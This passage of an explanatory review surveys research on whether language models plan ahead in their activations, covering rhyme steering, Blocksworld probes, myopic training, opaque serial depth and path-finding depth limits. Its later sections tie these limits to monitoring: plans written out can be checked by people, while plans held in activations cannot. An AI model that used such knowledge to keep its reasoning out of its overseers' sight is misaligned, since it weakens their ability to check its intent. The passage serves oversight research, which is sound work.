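The last column gives the change from replacing the two heads as a share of the change from full steering. In the first row, that is $(4.61 + 2.6)/(5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89$. In the last row, replacing the two heads recovered two thirds of the effect, but the model's original continuation was still more likely.

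Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They do this throughout the second line, but their output matters only in some places, usually towards the end. This is consistent with the model keeping the rhyme available and using it where it affects word choice. The four couplets are too few to show how general this is. A different head was important in question answering, so the model doesn't seem to have a single planning mechanism for all tasks.

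### Future moves in Blocksworld

*Unlocking the Future* (2024) is the study closest to the written planning tests. Men, Cao and colleagues looked for future moves in the activations of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, as the models solved Blocksworld problems.

Men and colleagues first had to fine-tune Llama-2 and Vicuna on optimal plans. They also made the task easier by turning it into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. At each step, the model was given the correct earlier steps and had to name the block to pick up or the place to put it. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, Llama-2 filled every blank correctly in 61% of the plans and Vicuna in 63%. The researchers then analysed 400 correctly solved problems.

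Researchers trained probes to predict the answers to later steps from the activations at the current one. At the first of six steps, which together make up only three moves, a probe on Llama-2 predicted the answer to the sixth with 51% accuracy. The answers to nearer steps were easier to predict.

The sixth answer is whatever the last block goes on top of. The problems have four piles, so the goal in the prompt leaves at most four candidates, and piles that are already correct at the start can rule out some of these. A probe that picked up traces of the start and the goal could therefore do much better than the 17% or so expected from random guessing among six blocks, even if the model had not decided on its last move, so random guessing isn't the best comparison. The probe's test set also had only 80 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

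Men and colleagues then tested whether earlier steps influence later ones. They hid the colours in all previous steps from the model's attention and made one step visible again. In Vicuna, making only step two visible raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They took this as causal proof that the model looks ahead.

But a model that chooses one move at a time also has to track where its earlier moves left the blocks. The experiment shows that later decisions depend on earlier steps, not that the model made those decisions in advance. A stronger test would change the representation of a future move and check whether the moves before it change, as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes. The results show that activations can contain information about later moves in Blocksworld, but not that the models use it to plan.

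### Deliberate preparation or useful leftovers

More generally, activations might contain information about later words because something the model computes to predict the next word also happens to be useful further on. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that isn't needed yet because it will help later.

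Ordinary training allows pre-caching. The total loss (prediction error) is the sum of the losses $\ell_j$ at all positions in the text, and training adjusts the model according to

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{j} \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the model's parameters as it uses them at position $i$. The terms with $i < j$ reward a computation at an earlier position for reducing the error at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still look back at its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them.

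They first built an artificial task that two-layer models could hardly do without preparation. The task mainly involved adding up ten sine values from earlier inputs, and calculating each sine when its input arrived was much easier than calculating all ten at once. Ordinary models learned to calculate the values in advance. On one version of the task, their normalised error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero. So transformers, the type of network behind these language models, can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

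With ordinary text, it made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and measured the loss per token:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of access to earlier text. Nearly everything GPT-2 gains from its earlier activations could therefore be a by-product of predicting the earlier tokens. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested.

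These averages are compatible with planning in poems. Few words in ordinary text require preparation several words ahead, so a model could plan all its rhymes with little effect on its average loss. Pre-caching is also broader than planning. The model in the sine task stores values for later use, but it doesn't select a particular output in advance or arrange anything to lead up to one.

How far ahead models prepare also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also encoded much about later ones.

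### Information that a model doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that successful probing, which has often counted as evidence of planning, is not enough to show it. Their example is a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, but the task requires no planning.

Like Maar and colleagues, they therefore require a representation to cause both the later word and a context that suits it. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", already represents "Austin", and then writes "is Austin". That would count as forward planning if removing the representation stopped the model from writing "Austin", but not as backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

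In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with interventions on the same rhyming task in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used probes to try to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, they did far better, and in the largest model of each family the line break clearly held more information about the rhyme than the next position.

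To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the activations at one position in the first run with those from the second. After one such replacement, a model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The next table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced all layers at once:

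| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the line instead. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, with the influence moving there from the last word around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

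The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of first lines, but the contrast between 67% and at most 7% is large enough to hold even if they are somewhat off. This contrast shows why a successful probe, in Blocksworld or in poetry, can't establish that a model is acting on a plan.

The high figures for the last word don't establish planning either. Replacing its activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different word to rhyme with. A model that doesn't use the line break may still prepare for the rhyme by attending directly to the last word as it writes. Ma and Rui's experiment shows where the information about the rhyme is, but it doesn't test whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme.

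### Why the results for small models differ

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is present even in models with 1 billion parameters. The other two studies appear to contradict this. Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one of the 14 models they tested. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found hardly any backward planning in couplets.

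Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui mostly about position. In both studies, intervening at the last word changed the rhyme in nearly all the models tested. Intervening at the line break changed it in Gemma 3 27B but not in the Qwen and Llama models. Maar and colleagues also changed the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is about the words leading up to the rhyme. They steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line, and the largest model switched in about 40% of cases. Then they removed the last word from the line written with steering and from the original line, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, though it should have done so more often after the new line if that line had led up to the rhyme.

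This test may be less sensitive than the regeneration test. The first line was still in the prompt and the model was still being steered, so it was likely to produce the new rhyme whatever the middle words were. In the regeneration test, only those words could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search also missed many of the relevant features, so their steering probably changed only part of the rhyme representation. Maar and colleagues used an average difference, which doesn't depend on finding individual features.

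The choice of model matters too, because a model that often fails to rhyme gives little opportunity to observe preparation for a rhyme. Qwen3 models rhyme poorly for their size. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma3 1B (trained further to follow instructions) rhymed slightly better than that of Qwen3 8B.

The two studies measured different things about the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the right article after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always predicted "a". Maar and colleagues measured whether steering makes either article more common, which can happen even in a model that often gets the article wrong. They also kept only questions that at least two of three smaller models had answered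 correctly, and their prompt included one solved example with "a" and one with "an".

Hanna and Ameisen found the beginnings of a planning mechanism in mid-sized models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated features that favour "an". Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. When the researchers multiplied their activations by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The effect was close to zero when the correct article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

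They also found features that prepare for a short phrase, though only in a small minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer models in ordinary stories, the models sometimes adapted the preceding words to fit, and larger models did so more often. Small models therefore show some preparation for later words, but the evidence that they prepare several words ahead depends heavily on the regeneration test.

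Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. During training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, which supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. They expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan because it trains the model on its own outputs, where it does have to continue from them.

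## Whether failure at explicit planning counts against implicit planning

Maar and colleagues found signs of implicit planning in all 23 of their models, but they also review reasons for doubting that language models can plan. They cite three studies as evidence that explicit planning is weak, and say that a general argument against planning in language models applies to implicit planning too. A sceptic could turn the failures at written plans into a case against implicit planning like this:

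1. Language models mostly fail when they have to write a valid plan.
2. They fail because they lack the ability to plan.
3. Planning in hidden activations requires the same ability.
4. Therefore, language models can't plan implicitly, or can do so only poorly.

Maar and colleagues reply that models that are weak at explicit planning may still plan in simpler, heuristic ways. People do this too. They are often poor planners in general, but they plan ahead when they speak.

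The argument is valid, but whether premise 1 is true depends on the model. Most of the plans GPT-4 wrote in 2023 failed, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of the competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. The argument can therefore only apply to models that answer without a long chain of thought.

### What the cited studies measured

Maar and colleagues cite three studies for premise 1. One is the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues. The other two did not measure whether a language model can write a valid plan for a classical planning problem.

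Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Leave It to Large Language Models! Correction and Planning with Memory Integration*, built a system for household tasks in a simulated home. A language model receives an instruction, such as "heat the soup", and a list of objects. It writes subtasks such as "pick up cup", and other software moves a simulated robot to carry them out. If a subtask fails, the language model makes a new plan.

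The system completed 18.6% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 17.8% in unfamiliar ones. These low scores don't show that the model planned badly, because a plan can be reasonable given what the model knew and still fail. For example, a plan that starts with picking up an egg can fail because the egg is in the fridge, where the robot can't see it. In a classical planning problem, by contrast, the prompt describes the whole start state.

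Zhang and colleagues suspect that most failures came from the software that carries out the subtasks. When they replaced the language model with larger ones, the success rate rose by less and less, which would make sense if something else was limiting the system. They also present the language model as an improvement over two older systems, which completed fewer than 1% of the tasks after training on the same small number of examples.

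One result in the study looks more like a failure of planning. Without the part that makes a new plan after a failure, the system completed only 4.65% of the tasks. Plans made in advance rarely worked in this setting, but a good planner that couldn't see inside the fridge would also rarely make a plan that worked the first time.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, asked models to write a Python program that solves every task in a planning domain. The model first describes a strategy in pseudocode, a structured outline of a program. It follows this outline to write plans for a few small tasks, VAL checks the plans, and the model corrects the outline. Finally, it turns the outline into a program, which it debugs on the same tasks.

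The best setup, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved an average of 82% of the test tasks across 17 domains. This is hardly evidence of weak planning, although VAL and the debugging helped a lot. Stein and colleagues cite other studies as evidence that ordinary models tend to do badly when they produce plans directly, but add that reasoning models do much better.

The evidence for premise 1 therefore comes from Valmeekam and colleagues. Their study is enough to support it for the models of 2023.

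### The constant-time argument

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make a general argument that doesn't depend on test scores. They point out that a language model takes constant time to produce each token, and argue that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

One example is the yes/no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if it exists. If there is no proof, the search may never end, and no program can always tell the two cases apart. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" straight away spends the same time on easy and hard versions, so it can't always be right.

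This is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every question of this kind. Blocksworld is different because each problem has a finite number of states. With three blocks there are only 22, so a fixed amount of computation could in principle find the right action in each one. The limit matters more as the number of blocks grows.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model can write a chain of thought, and reply that this changes the nature of the prompt or the training. Their reply is reasonable if the question is what a model can work out before its next token. But it also means that their argument doesn't apply to a reasoning model's answer as a whole, because such a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder, as o1-preview did.

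*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the argument more exact by counting the operations that have to happen one after another, rather than relying on the time per token. That time isn't strictly constant, because a transformer looks back at all the earlier tokens and so does more work on a longer text, but much of this work happens in parallel. Adding four numbers, for example, counts as two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

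They define opaque serial depth as the longest such sequence that a model can run without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, with $T$ tokens of text, it is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T.$$

At the model's maximum text length, this comes to 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

A model can't get around this limit by spreading a long calculation over the activations of several tokens. Each layer can read what the layers below it computed at earlier tokens, but not what the layers above it did. Once a calculation reaches the top layer, it can continue only through the token the model writes. Extra tokens allow more work in parallel, and the pre-caching experiments of Wu and colleagues showed that a model can store results that will be useful later.

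So the limit on computation per token rules out a search of unlimited length before producing a word. A model could still look a few steps ahead, use rules of thumb learned in training, or choose a later word and prepare for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude only that a network with limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning before a single token. They base this on a result about planning with uncertain outcomes, a problem that computer scientists believe low-depth circuits can't solve in general.

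### Hard and easy planning problems

Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, seems to strengthen the sceptic's case. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size, but every known method can take exponentially long. The plan itself can also be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

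We can't expect a network with a fixed amount of computation per token to solve all such problems before it produces its first word. But the same result applies to classical planners. One of them, LAMA, failed on 156 of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used, and nobody concludes from this that it can't plan.

The result also covers every planning domain, and a single domain can be much easier. In Blocksworld, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding a valid one is easy. GPT-4 only had to find a valid plan, for problems with at most five blocks, so complexity can't explain why it failed.

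In Stein and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved every Blocksworld test task in all three runs. A planner that looks for shortest plans solved 79% with the same limit of 45 seconds per task, and 87% with half an hour. A satisficing planner, which accepts longer plans, also solved every task. Across domains, most of the successful programs that the researchers examined simply go through the goals or objects one by one and produce the actions for each.

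A language model couldn't run such a program for arbitrarily many blocks before writing its first token. But it doesn't have to, because it runs through the network again for each action it writes. It only has to keep track of where the blocks are and choose the next action correctly.

### Listing actions without working them out first

In the one-shot test of 2023, the worked example went straight from the problem to the plan, and GPT-4 answered the same way. The test therefore partly measured implicit planning. When the model writes its first action, it hasn't yet written the rest of the plan, so any information about later actions has to be in its activations.

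In the three-block problem, for example, picking up B is a poor first action because A, which must end up on top, is still under C. The model has to take this into account to identify the action as poor.

GPT-4's failures are therefore some evidence against implicit planning in Blocksworld. They are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a poor first action doesn't ruin a Blocksworld plan, and a model can solve the problems with hardly any foresight if it always begins by taking the towers apart.

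Even this simple approach requires knowing where the blocks are, and GPT-4 often lost track of them.

The 2023 chain-of-thought test also suggests that look-ahead was not the only problem. If GPT-4 had failed only because it couldn't work out enough in its activations, writing out its reasoning should have helped, but its score barely changed. But the fixed format left little room to compare alternatives.

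A valid plan doesn't prove implicit planning either. A model might have learned to put one block on another only when the lower block is in its final position. In the three-block problem, C stands on A, which still has to move, so the model wouldn't put B on C yet. Following this rule takes a few look-ups but no search through future moves. The model would be planning implicitly only if a representation of a later action, such as "stack B on C", influenced its earlier actions.

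### Task demands

Premise 2 rests on the assumption that a model that fails at written plans lacks the ability to plan. But a test always requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, a young child who could solve a problem may still give a wrong answer because the question was hard to understand.

One way to check for this is to change the task's other demands while keeping the planning problem the same. The zero-shot tests of 2023 happened to do this. GPT-4 solved about twice as many Blocksworld problems in English as in PDDL, so it evidently failed many of the PDDL problems for reasons other than being unable to find a plan.

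Stein and colleagues made a similar comparison with names. They rewrote seven domains in new but meaningful words, so that a ferry carrying cars became a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. They also made versions with numbered names such as "action_1". The programs that GPT-4o wrote solved the following shares of tasks on average over three runs:

| Domain | Original names | New meaningful names | Numbered names |
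|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Gripper | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Miconic | 68% | 67% | 33% |
| Average of all seven | 76% | 76% | 35% |

The average was the same with the squirrel-like names, so GPT-4o wasn't just repeating programs it had seen for these domains. But its score fell by more than half with numbered names. As with Mystery Blocksworld, the meaningless names may have hidden the model's ability, or the meaningful ones may have supplied part of the solution. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

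Task demands can't explain all of the failures, though. GPT-4 failed on about two thirds of the Blocksworld problems even when they were in plain English, the easiest version for it. Anyone who blames a task demand for those failures should be able to show that removing it raises the score.

The success of o1-preview may not be such a demonstration. It solved nearly all of the same problems when it could write freely before answering, but it had also received training in how to reason, which may have created an ability that GPT-4 didn't have. In that case, the 2023 test result was accurate for GPT-4.

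Tests of implicit planning also have task demands. A model must be able to tell which words rhyme before it can prepare for a rhyme, and Qwen3 models are rather bad at rhyming. A failure on couplets can therefore be as misleading about planning ability as a failure in Mystery Blocksworld.

### Why a rhyme is easier than a tower

Premise 3, that planning in activations requires the same ability as writing a plan, is the weakest. To plan a rhyme, a model has to choose one later word, or perhaps only a sound, and write the words before it to fit. The words it writes along the way don't change which words rhyme with "brick".

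In Blocksworld, by contrast, the model has to update the state after every action, and an early success can block a later goal.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing what kinds of steps a task involves and combining those steps into a plan that works. They argue that many claims about planning in language models come from tasks in which the parts of the goal hardly affect each other. By that standard, writing a rhyming couplet involves little planning, so the experiments on rhymes don't contradict their view of Blocksworld.

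Maar and colleagues also accept that rhyming doesn't take much planning ability, and note that earlier researchers generated poetry with relatively simple tools. GPT-4's failures in Blocksworld are therefore a poor reason to expect that a model won't prepare for a rhyme, and success with rhymes gives little reason to expect that a model can solve Blocksworld problems.

The number of tokens between a plan and its goal is a poor measure of how hard the planning is. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote chains of thought that justified it. They count this as implicit planning, since the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the justification. The answer may come hundreds of tokens later, but it is a single choice that the model can make at the start.

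This evidence is weaker than that from the steering experiments, because the nudge remains in the prompt. The model can read it again at every token, so it need not have computed the answer in advance.

### Planning depth without a chain of thought

Researchers can measure how many steps a model can look ahead when it has to answer immediately, instead of inferring its implicit planning ability from written plans. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) does this with a path-finding task. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis chose this task over Blocksworld because simple heuristics can produce a fair number of correct answers in Blocksworld.

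Suppose two paths lead away from S. One goes through A and B to C, and the other goes through D and E to F. The model receives the connections and has to name the first step from S to F. The answer is D, but nothing at S distinguishes it from A. To find this, the model has to trace the path back from F to E and from E to D without writing anything down. Longer paths require more of these steps, while extra paths only add wrong options.

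The researchers gave a model credit for a path length if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of paths. This is a generous standard. For GPT-5.4, they turned the reasoning mode off. The longest paths that the models could handle were:

| Model | Preparation | Steps on each path |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
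| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | None | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than the other models, but fine-tuned GPT-4o got only two steps further. Larger models were much better at handling many paths but improved far less at handling long ones.

Models trained to write out the backward search solved paths of 20 steps, the longest in the test, after only 20 training updates. The task is therefore easy for a model that can write out the search.

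The limits in the table depend partly on how the networks were trained. Models that had learned from five-step paths also did better than chance on paths of up to eight steps, but models trained only on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer. They also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that small transformers trained on short and long paths together could handle at least 15 steps.

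Even after learning the method, the fine-tuned models had difficulty carrying it out on paths longer than those in their training. They often named a later place on the correct path instead of the first step. In Qwen 2.5-7B, such answers made up 95% of the errors. The model had started in the right place and traced the path back, but stopped too early.

These results are better evidence about implicit planning than the 2023 Blocksworld scores, because the task leaves few other explanations. They support a limited version of the sceptic's conclusion, that language models can look only a few steps ahead in their activations. A model with this limit could still plan a rhyme, which probably takes very few steps.

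The task is also artificial. Real text often contains clues that make it unnecessary to trace a whole path, so a model may sometimes be able to prepare more than seven steps ahead. Fine-tuning might have raised GPT-5.4's score, but the researchers couldn't fine-tune it, and they tested no newer model.

### Whether better written plans show better implicit planning

If failure at written planning is weak evidence about implicit planning, success may be weak evidence too. GPT-5 solved ten times as many competition tasks as GPT-4.1, but it first wrote a long chain of thought. Each written token can record an intermediate result, so a model can produce much longer plans without looking any further ahead when it computes each token.

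The path-finding results fit this explanation. Although GPT-5.4 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o in general, it could handle paths only one step longer without examples or a chain of thought.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a measure similar to opaque serial depth, with a more specific standard for what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measure has grown slowly in open-weight models and mostly follows the number of layers. By design, it doesn't change when developers train an existing model with reinforcement learning, so such training can greatly improve a model's written plans without changing this limit.

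Implicit planning could improve even under a fixed limit, because a model may learn to use the same layers better. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of implicit planning in instruction-tuned models than in the versions without this training, and suggest that training after pretraining may help.

Training can even teach a model to carry out in its activations a method it first learned to write out. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer to write out the backward search, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. When there were two paths, it could then answer perfectly without writing out the search for paths of up to six steps, twice the length it had managed before. This worked less well with more paths.

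The difference between explicit and implicit planning matters for safety because people can check a written plan for signs of harmful intent, but can't read a plan in the activations in the same way. Xu and colleagues argue that if models can't plan far ahead without writing, they will have to write out complex plans, where people can see them.
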